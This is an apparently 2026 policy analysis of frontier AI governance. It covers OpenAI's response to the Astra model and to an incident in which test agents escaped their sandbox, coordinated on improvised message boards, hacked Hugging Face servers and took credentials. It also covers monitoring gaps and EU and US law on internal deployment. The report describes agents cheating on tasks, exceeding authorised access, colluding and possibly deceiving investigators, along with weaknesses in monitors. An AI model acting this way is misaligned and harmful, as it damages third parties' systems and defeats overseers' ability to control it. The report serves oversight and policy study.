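OpenAI's handling of Astra gives some idea of the evidence the company wants. Testers had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both, escaped the browser's protections to run commands on the computer, and gave an ordinary user account full control of the operating system. This is close to the more severe class of exploit that Johnston thought the definition might require.

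On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's agentic use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold. The company also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training runs and other uses of models with tools. It estimated that the expanded system used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

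These burdensome measures are evidence that the framework can affect internal work, though OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. It restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

OpenAI could argue that it had specified adequate safeguards by the time it resumed each activity, which would satisfy the wording. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the 2025 framework has no Critical standard to compare the safeguards with. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was still under way, and two weeks later OpenAI judged Astra by the existing definitions.

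OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework by early December. Its 18 November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release, with its own alignment tests and close monitoring. This approach is clearer than that of the 2025 text, but it does not settle what the disputed clause meant in February.

### Who interprets the trigger

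In these cases, OpenAI determined its own obligations by writing the definitions, choosing the tests and deciding what an inconclusive result meant. When critics objected to its reading of the February clause, it relied on what it had intended, which only the company could know. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a model ships.

Anyone subject to a rule has to interpret it first. A taxpayer decides which expenses to deduct before the tax authority sees the return, and nobody calls that an abuse. OpenAI also knows more about its models than outsiders do, and it has sometimes chosen the more burdensome interpretation, as when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High without proof that the model met that threshold. It published its reading of the disputed clause on launch day rather than concealing it.

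The Midas Project, unlike a tax authority reviewing a deduction, could not demand evidence from OpenAI or reject its claim. It could object only because OpenAI had released the model. Public release also made it possible for outsiders to object to Google's Deep Think update.

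## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The model behind most of the break-in at Hugging Face had no customers, and OpenAI never planned to release it. OpenAI monitored most of its internal coding agents and had several layers of protection on its products, but few of these safeguards covered the cybersecurity tests where the incident began. OpenAI also decided which dates and questions outside investigators could examine afterwards.

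### From a cybersecurity test to a break-in

In early July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found unauthorised ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then searched other organisations' systems for anything that might help.

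Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The unreleased research model was responsible for most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol for a smaller part. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. No human directed the attack, and some agents declined to join it when they saw what the others were doing.

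Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems. They could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or products.

Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have been impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when it let them reason for longer.

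Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing before release.

### Which safeguards were running

OpenAI's safeguards varied depending on where a model was running. The table shows what OpenAI has disclosed about the period before the incident. Auto-review is a Codex feature in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before they take effect.

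| Where the model ran | Safeguards in use | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Released products | Filters against dangerous hacking requests; system prompts that tell agents to stay within bounds; auto-review | Auto-review is a mode that OpenAI recommends to Codex customers |
| Training runs | Sandboxes; chain-of-thought monitoring on many frontier runs | No monitoring on some runs in which models used tools; product safeguards often absent |
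| Internal coding agents | Chain-of-thought monitoring of a "significant majority" of use | The remaining use |
| The July evaluations | Sandboxes, network restrictions and ordinary security alerts | No chain-of-thought monitoring, hacking filters, product system prompts or auto-review |

The evaluations had the weakest coverage of the four, even though their purpose was to have models attack software. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand and relied on it heavily. No automated system was monitoring the agents' reasoning when they found previously unknown flaws in a service connected to the sandbox.

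It is less clear how much of its training OpenAI monitored. OpenAI wrote in its public summary that it had monitored many frontier training runs, but wrote in its technical report that monitoring had historically focused on internal coding "rather than research workloads". Both statements could be true if the monitored runs were a small part of all research.

The difference matters because the behaviour began in training. OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning from a run that contributed to the research model and found that, as training went on, agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Either OpenAI had not been monitoring that run, or its monitoring had not led anyone to correct the problem. Wider coverage would help in the first case, but the second would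 require better monitors or a better response to their alerts.

### Why capability tests use fewer safeguards

Developers remove some protections during capability tests to learn the most a model can do. Suppose a model can complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but a filter blocks 55 of those 60. A test with the filter on would score the model at five, and the developer might conclude that it needed little protection. Someone who stole the weights could still use the model's full ability. To measure full ability, OpenAI also gave some agents far more reasoning effort than its customers can use.

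This is a good reason to turn off filters and refusals, which directly change the score, but a poor reason to leave out chain-of-thought monitoring. A monitor that only reads a model's reasoning does not stop the model from completing its task. If staff halt the test after an alarm, they lose some data, but by then the test has probably gone wrong.

The other two safeguards are less clear-cut. A system prompt that urges caution could make a model less willing to attack even its assigned target, which would lower the score. OpenAI could measure this effect by running the test with and without the prompt. Auto-review could let agents attack the assigned target and block actions against anything else, though the reviewing model would sometimes confuse the two.

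Capability tests also need strong containment because developers run them when they know least about a new model. The sandbox has to withstand the model's full ability, which the test is meant to measure. OpenAI now monitors such evaluations, so it evidently does not think monitoring spoils the results.

### How much the missing safeguards would have helped

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models try to compromise other systems while working on ExploitGym. The company found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the production system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools).

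The figure supports the view that the stripped-down configuration contributed to the incident, but it is less precise than it looks. The word "can" suggests the best result rather than the average. In its technical report, OpenAI credits the drop to ChatGPT's harness in one passage and to Codex's in another, where it calls the experiments preliminary. OpenAI had shut down the research model by 25 July, so the test may have used a different one. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison without it.

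Even a hundredfold fall in the rate of attempted break-ins could leave a serious risk in a large test. Suppose one agent in five would try to break into other systems under the research configuration, and one in 500 under the production configuration. A test with 10,000 agents would then produce about 20 attempts under the production configuration instead of 2,000. Twenty may be enough if one agent succeeds and tells the others how, as happened in July.

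OpenAI also ran auto-review on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. This result is useful because auto-review can stop an action before it happens. However, auto-review would still have missed some dangerous actions, and OpenAI does not explain how it chose the records.

The second main figure concerns chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI concluded that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitors better at detecting the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. The result therefore shows how well the new monitors detect a case their designers had already studied. It is weak evidence of how OpenAI's early-July monitors would have performed, or of how the new ones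 will handle a different kind of attack. OpenAI also doesn't report a false alarm rate, which would affect how seriously staff took an alert.

The timing is plausible because the agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face. A monitor that missed the first two days of misconduct could still have given a day's notice. The agents' written reasoning was also often blunt. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, which an ordinary monitor might well have flagged without hindsight.

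An early alert would have prevented the breach only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI's responders had received a relevant warning two weeks earlier.

### Warnings from late May onwards

| Date | What people or systems noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
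| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to a shared service | Staff rebuilt the service and revoked the agents' credentials; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | Staff began stopping the tests, and connected them with Hugging Face the next day |

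Responders knew on 27 June that agents were using the message board. On 5 July, according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response still did not know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant. They treated the outage as a security fault and repaired the flaw they had found. This was reasonable, but it did not remove the agents' tendency to look for another way out, and they found one within about a day of the tests restarting.

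Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data had been affected. Forlini takes the late discovery as proof that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. This is true of the evaluations, where the monitors that might have detected the agents' intentions were not running. But the May and June warnings reached people at OpenAI who recognised at least part of the problem. OpenAI has acknowledged that it escalated some early signals poorly and should have responded to them sooner.

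The incident therefore had two causes within the company. Its monitoring did not cover the evaluations, and its staff had no clear rule for what to do when an agent broke out of its limits. Extending the monitoring to them would have produced more alerts but would not have settled who had to stop the test.

### New monitoring rules by model capability

In August, OpenAI changed what its rules cover and how it responds. The new rules depend on how capable a model is and what it is doing, whether or not OpenAI intends to release it. In its 18 August statement on pacing, OpenAI required monitoring of the following work when the model has access to tools.

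| Work with tools | Below GPT-5.6 Sol's capability | At Sol's level or higher | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and evaluations | Not required | Required | Required |
| All other use | Not required | Not required | Required |

The last column reflects OpenAI's view, as of 7 August, that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities. The July evaluations would almost certainly fall under the new rules, since they involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the research model was of comparable size.

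The middle column still does not require monitoring of everyday internal use of a Sol-level model, such as a coding agent that edits training software. OpenAI already monitored most of that use and aims eventually to cover every model connected to tools, but it could abandon that aim more easily than a requirement. Another gap is that a smaller model that is unusually good at hacking might fall below Sol's general level. OpenAI's strictest isolation rules, which apply to all cyber-related work, would help to contain such a model, but they do not require anyone to monitor its reasoning.

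The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system identifies a concern. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

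This reverses the burden of proof that applied in June, when on-call staff let a test continue although they knew its agents were misbehaving. Staff would now need a positive reason to let such a test continue, if the alert counted as severe. An hour would probably have been fast enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to administrator-level control across several clusters. It might be too slow for an agent that can do its damage in a few minutes.

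Monitoring a model's reasoning has a further weakness, because written reasoning does not always reflect the model's real motives, according to research cited by Fortune (2026), some of it by Anthropic. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI replied that the company designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning. If that fails, the detectors that inspect internal activity offer some protection. But the system as a whole is not yet robust. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system for misalignment and found several new vulnerabilities.

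Outsiders also cannot tell how much of OpenAI's work the system covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose what share of its total computing power it monitors. Its 20% estimate would be correct whether the system covered a tenth of OpenAI's computing or nearly all of it.

### The limits of the outside investigation

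OpenAI invited two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's report, gives the terms of their study. Those terms set a second limit on what assurance covered, this time in the inquiry into a failure.

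OpenAI chose 26 June as the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the shared service that day, and 13 July as the end date because that was the day of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had no authority to check the reason for the start date, and nearly all the records they examined came from 7 July or later.

The agents first posted on a message board on 12 May, and OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, a span of 69 days. The official period covers 18 of those days, and the records mostly cover seven. Those seven days were the natural place to start because they include the whole attack on Hugging Face, but they leave out the behaviour's origins in training, the warning in late May and most of the break-in at OpenAI.

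The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions. Six dealt with which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. The agreement excluded:

- whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
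- how the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it
- how well the safeguards worked
- how far the security breach extended
- the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies

The fourth exclusion matters most for coverage because it means METR did not test OpenAI's hundredfold figure or its claim about an earlier alert. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before publication and were not asked to confirm it. OpenAI had other outside help, including the security firm CrowdStrike, which validated key findings. But OpenAI had retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers and has not made clear whether the firm checked either claim.

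OpenAI planned a two-day visit at the end of July, then invited the investigators back twice in August after they raised questions about the data, for a total of six days on site. The number of agent records they had grew from about 285 to about 1,300, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. METR could not question the research model, which OpenAI said it had also locked away from its own researchers. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They warn that its analysis often favored the agents too readily, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

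OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotes from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR could say whether the redactions had removed anything important. It reports that none affected its conclusions, apart from those it marks in the text.

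Critics considered the team too small and the scope too narrow. Some objected to the word "independent" because OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite the same people next time. Others thought the investigators should have withdrawn when they learned the coordination had started before the records they were studying began. Defenders pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data and may have wanted to protect research secrets.

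The investigators wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had influenced their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. But they stood by their conclusions, praised OpenAI's staff for being forthcoming, and thought the inquiry set a strong precedent. This is a reasonable defence of what they published, especially as they disclosed the terms and the gaps in their data. It does not address the complaint about scope, because accurate answers to seven questions cannot make up for the questions that the agreement ruled out. The investigators could not have answered every question in six days, but OpenAI could have given the rest to another team.

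One of the excluded questions soon became pressing. On 7 September, 12 days after METR published its report, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) described an earlier incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI had kept quiet about the incident for weeks and confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found activity on other websites, before and after the period they had first identified. The researchers believed these agents belonged to a separate group that had permission to use the web, so they had no sandbox to escape. If so, better containment in the July evaluations would not have stopped them.

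## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in never went on sale, and European law is unclear on whether it covers such models. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Like other EU product safety laws, the Act mostly ties a company's duties to supplying a product, and no article states plainly whether internal deployment counts as supply. A voluntary Code of Practice describes in more detail what developers of the most capable models should do, but it cannot extend the Act's scope.

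### Two entry points

The Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many different products. The AI Act's *Recital 97* explains that a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. (Recitals are the numbered explanatory paragraphs that come before the binding articles of an EU law.)

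Under Article 2, the AI Act can apply to a company that develops AI, which the Act calls a provider, in two main ways.

| | Placing on the market | Putting into service |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider does | Makes something available in the Union for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free | Supplies a system for first use, either to another user or for its "own use in the Union" |
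| AI systems | Covered | Covered |
| General-purpose models | Covered | Not mentioned |

The words "own use" in Article 3(11) let the Act apply to a company that has no customers for a system. Without them, a developer could argue that it had never supplied its internal tools to anyone.

However, Article 3(11) refers only to systems, and the Act imposes few requirements on most systems. Its heavier requirements apply to those it classes as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification systems. A coding agent would not normally be classed as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also postponed the high-risk requirements until December 2027 at the earliest.

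The duties that would matter most for an internal research model apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training passes a set amount of computation. Under the text the Council of the EU adopted, providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Anyone arguing that these duties apply to a model that only staff can use must show that the Act's coverage of the system extends to the model inside it.

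### From "own use" to the model

Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, examines the arguments on both sides. The commentary favours covering most internal use but calls the question open. Its main argument has four steps:

1. A company that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider.
2. When the company gives staff in the Union access to the system, it supplies the system for its own use. It has therefore put the system into service, and Article 2(1)(a) applies.
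3. Recital 97 says that if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, even though no customer has used the model.

Pistillo adds that a model needs an interface, tools and permissions to do much useful work inside a company. Nearly every model in internal use is therefore part of a system, so the argument would leave out only models that nobody had yet connected to anything.

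The second step is the strongest because, although the Act does not define "supply", the words "own use" would be redundant if supply always required a second party. The main doubt is about where the system is used. Pistillo gives the example of a developer whose employees in EU offices can use an internal system. If only employees in California could use it, the company would not have put it into service in the Union.

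Article 2(1)(c) partly closes that gap. It applies to foreign providers and users when a system's output "is used in the Union", for example when engineers in Dublin run code that an agent in California wrote. But it probably covers only the system, not the model. Recital 97 extends coverage to a model when the system that contains it is on the market or in service, and the definition of putting into service requires use in the Union. A developer could therefore avoid the model duties by keeping an unreleased model away from its European staff, which would cause little disruption if most of its researchers worked elsewhere.

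### Weak points in the argument for coverage

The third step is the weakest because it relies on a recital. Article 2(1)(a) mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. Article 3(63), which defines these models, also excludes any model used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before it reaches the market. If building a model into an internal agent counts as placing it on the market, this exclusion ends when staff start using the agent. If not, the exclusion could last as long as the company keeps the model to itself.

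A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. Pistillo relies on this principle to reject a broad research exemption suggested by another recital. The same principle limits Recital 97, which can support coverage of internal use only if the phrase "placing on the market" is flexible enough to include it.

Pistillo points to the EU's deforestation regulation, under which commercial activity includes use in a trader's own business. If the AI Act used the term the same way, a developer could place a model on the market by giving it to its own engineers. But Pistillo acknowledges that this interpretation strains the natural meaning of the phrase and would leave little difference between the two entry points. Pistillo finds the argument from Recital 97 more persuasive, though it needs some of the same flexibility.

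Recital 97 also states that the model duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exception only in a footnote, although it is one of the best arguments against coverage.

However, the next sentence of the AI Act's recital states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Because this sentence directly follows the exception, the most natural reading is that the exception does not cover the most capable models, which are also the ones that outsiders worry about most. A developer could reply that no obligation is "relevant" to a model that has never reached the market, but this reply is weak because the word "always" would then add little.

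The European Commission has given some support to covering models used internally. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list examples of placing a model on the market, which, as the law firm Freshfields notes, include use for internal processes as well as software libraries and mobile apps. Pistillo cites the internal-process example in favour of a broad interpretation. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* limits this example to processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. The Commission therefore accepts that a model can be placed on the market without leaving the company, but not that every internal use counts. Its guidance does not bind the courts.

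Pistillo's last argument is about the purpose of the law. If the Act covered internal systems but not those built on general-purpose models, it would regulate weaker tools and ignore stronger ones. This would be a poor result, but that is only modest evidence of what legislators intended. Pistillo concedes that the result might fit a law whose duties for general-purpose models are generally lighter than its duties for systems.

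### The research exclusions

Article 2(6) excludes from the Act models and systems that a company has developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A developer might claim this exclusion for its research agents, but Pistillo considers it narrow because the word "sole" rules out a model with other uses. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research and keeps other systems used for research within the Act.

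The Act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research, so Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant or a full-size factory. By analogy, training a small model to misbehave to study the misbehaviour would be scientific research, while making a training cluster use its chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

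The comparison has limits, several of which Pistillo points out. Scale is a poor test, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but does pure science. Purpose is hard to judge, because a general discovery about how models learn may end up in the next product. Developers could also cite the EU's data protection law, which counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. Even so, it would be hard to argue that an agent that writes training code for a commercial model has only a scientific purpose.

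Developers might be able to avoid this. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo suggests that either one might qualify for the exemption without the other. If a developer put a general-purpose model inside an agent built only for scientific research, the agent could fall outside the Act. Recital 97 would then not bring the model under the Act, because the system containing it would not be covered.

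Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model or system before it reaches the market or enters service. Pistillo interprets this as a rule about timing, under which the Act applies only from first use onwards. A developer could go further and argue that when one model writes code for its successor, the Act might not apply to that work, because it is development on a model that is not yet on the market. But Article 2(8) excludes the development activity, not the tools a company uses for it, and Recital 25 supports keeping those tools within the Act.

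The clause is a bigger problem for internal testing, such as the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because it generally excludes testing before first use. It does not exclude testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, not tests that a developer meant to keep in a sandbox.

### Two readings of one model

Suppose a Californian company trains Model A, which has systemic risk, and never intends to release it. Thirty engineers in Dublin use it through a coding agent. The agent only writes training code for Model B, which the company plans to sell in Europe.

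| Question | Reading that covers Model A | Reading that leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Has the company put the agent into service? | Yes, for its own use in Dublin | Yes |
| Is Model A on the market? | Yes, because the company built it into the agent | No, because only staff can use it and they use it for development |
| Does the exception for internal processes apply? | No, because the code is essential to Model B and Model A has systemic risk | Yes, because Model B is not yet a product and engineers could write the code themselves |
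| Does the scientific research exclusion apply? | No, because the work serves a product | Possibly, but this reading does not need it |
| What must the company do? | Evaluate Model A, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Meet the few duties that apply to the agent |

Both readings cover the agent, but only one requires anyone to examine Model A for sabotage or dangerous capabilities. The reading that leaves Model A out follows the wording of the articles more closely, while the one that covers it makes better sense of Recital 97 as a whole and of the Commission's guidance. For a model with systemic risk, the reading that covers it seems slightly stronger, though a court could reasonably choose either.

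The result could depend on how heavily the company relies on Model A. If a model writes most of a company's production code, as Claude does at Anthropic, the company could hardly claim that the model is not essential to its products. But if the company cancelled Model B, there would be no product that needed the code. The reading that covers Model A would then have to rely on the sentence about systemic risk.

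### What the Code of Practice requires

Companies can show that they comply with the Act through the Code of Practice or by other adequate means. The Code's Safety and Security Chapter deals with systemic risk. Under Measures 1.2 and 4.2, which Pistillo quotes, companies that sign the Code must assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle". They may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that the risks are acceptable.

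These provisions suit internal deployment well. The Code defines "use" to include use by the company itself, and it lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. If a company used a model internally for six months before releasing it in Europe, the assessments would have to cover those months. But the Code does not extend the Act's scope, so if the Act does not cover Model A, the lifecycle measures do not apply to it.

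The main document the Code requires is a Model Report, a detailed account of one model, its risks and the measures against them. Kwon and Casper note that developers must produce this report when they place a model on the market. For internal systems, they say, the main document is the developer's Safety and Security Framework, which describes its general approach. If Recital 97 were applied strictly, the company would have to produce a Model Report once its Dublin engineers started using the agent, but Kwon and Casper do not assume that this happens in practice.

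The regulator may still learn about an internal model from a report on a released one. Under Measure 7.3, as quoted by Pistillo, companies must outline how they intend to develop a model further over the next six months, including by using other AI models. The report on a released model might therefore mention an internal model that the company plans to use in developing it. The regulator would learn that the internal model existed and roughly what it did, but would not necessarily receive its test results.

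Companies must reassess a model after a material change in its capabilities, but Kwon and Casper point out that companies decide for themselves what counts as material. This leaves more room for error with an internal model, which staff can change often. Suppose a company treats a 10% improvement as material, and staff improve the model by 2% every week. No single change would reach 10%, but after ten weeks the model would be about 22% better (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22). To catch this, the company would have to compare each version with the last one it assessed rather than with the previous week's.

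Incident reporting depends less on whether a model has been released. The Act's recitals refer to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", and Kwon and Casper say the Code's reporting duty applies throughout the model's lifecycle. In the Hugging Face case, the duty could cover the role of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, if the harm was severe enough. Whether it also covered the research model would depend on the dispute over scope, although OpenAI could hardly explain the incident without mentioning that model.

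### What a regulator would have on file

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could receive very different records on Model A depending on how the Act applies. The table covers the case where the company has signed the Code and already sells other models in Europe.

| Record | Model A released in Europe | Never released, but covered | Never released and not covered |
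|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that training has passed the computation threshold | Yes | Yes | No duty to send one |
| Safety and Security Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, because of the other models |
| Model Report | Yes | Yes, on a strict application of Recital 97 | No, but a report on Model B might mention Model A |
| Updates after material changes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Serious incident reports | Yes | Yes | No duty concerning Model A |

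The notice could be especially useful because its deadline does not depend on release. According to the text adopted by the Council of the EU, a provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. Companies plan their computing in advance, so they may know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold. But the recital describes the notice as a way to anticipate a model's arrival on the market. A company that believed the Act did not cover Model A would see no reason to send a notice.

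In the last column, the regulator would have a general policy and perhaps a brief mention of Model A. These would not show how many agents were running, what they could change or whether anyone had tested them.

### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models a year later. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an unofficial guide to the law, gives the maximum fine as 3% of turnover or €15 million.

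The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, left the dispute over internal use unresolved. It amended other parts of Article 2 but not the provisions on own use, general-purpose models and research. It also removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general legal force. According to the amending regulation, such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that companies comply with the law.

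The package did strengthen supervision of systems that companies build on their own models. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most of these systems, including when the provider is also the user. This provision fits the Dublin example closely, but it is only weak evidence that the Act covers Model A, because it determines which authority supervises a system and would apply equally to a company that uses the chatbot it sells.

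The AI Office can order a company to give it access to a system, explain how the system works and keep relevant records. It can also appoint outside experts, and it can use these powers on its own initiative before opening a formal investigation. A company that resists may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum would be €5 million a day.

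These powers could help the AI Office learn about internal systems that no report mentions, if it suspected they existed and knew what to ask for. On-site inspections would reveal less about most American developers, because inspectors may enter only premises in the Union. They could question the engineers in Dublin and copy their records, but not enter the California data centre where Model A runs.

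## California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill

European inspectors cannot enter a data centre in California, but several of the largest AI developers are based there and must follow the state's frontier AI law, SB 53. Both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, explicitly cover internal use. Under both laws, developers report publicly on the models they release and confidentially on the risks of using models internally. A federal bill from 2025 would let the government demand much more information, but its ban on deployment covers only systems that leave the developer's custody.

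### Who must comply

SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model, so the law can apply to it months before anyone uses the model.

Most of the duties on internal use apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that spent $5 billion of investors' money on training but had only $20 million in revenue would be exempt from these duties. It would still have to publish a basic report when it released a model and tell the state about serious incidents, but the law's penalties apply only to large developers.

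Both state laws deal with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The risk can arise from developing, storing or using a model as well as from deploying it, so the definition covers risks from models that never leave the company.

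### Public reports begin at release

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to help develop or evaluate the model. A developer could therefore send an unreleased model to ten testing firms without deploying it.

A developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. If a company uses a model internally for six months and then cancels the launch, it never has to publish this report.

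Much of the report's content would make little sense for a model without customers. California's legislature kept assessments of internal use private because it found that publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good argument for withholding details of a company's defences, but a less convincing one for not telling the public that a powerful model is in use at all.

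### The framework and internal use

A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, three of which bear directly on internal use:

- how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally"
- how it protects unreleased model weights against insiders and outsiders
- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight

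SB 53 sets the topics a developer must address, but the developer decides what to promise. A company that promises a two-week review before internal use takes on more legal risk than one that promises an "appropriate" review. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that the law sets no substantive safety standard for a model to meet before release, and it sets none for internal use either.

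The framework must still apply to the company's frontier models, and the law makes no exception for unreleased ones. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework may be open to challenge because it covers internal models only in some cases. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Three tests of "extensively"

Neither state law defines "extensively". The table applies three possible meanings to three invented uses at one company. A model-hour is one copy of the model running for one hour.

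| | Office assistant | Research fleet | Monitoring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who use it | 4,000 | 6 | 2 |
| Model-hours per day | 8,000 | 240,000 | 24 |
| Share of the company's computing | 1% | 30% | 0.003% |
| Human control | Staff approve every action | Staff check the work once a week | The agent changes monitoring software without approval |
| Extensive by number of staff? | Yes | No | No |
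| Extensive by computing? | No | Yes | No |
| Extensive by autonomy? | No | Yes | Yes |

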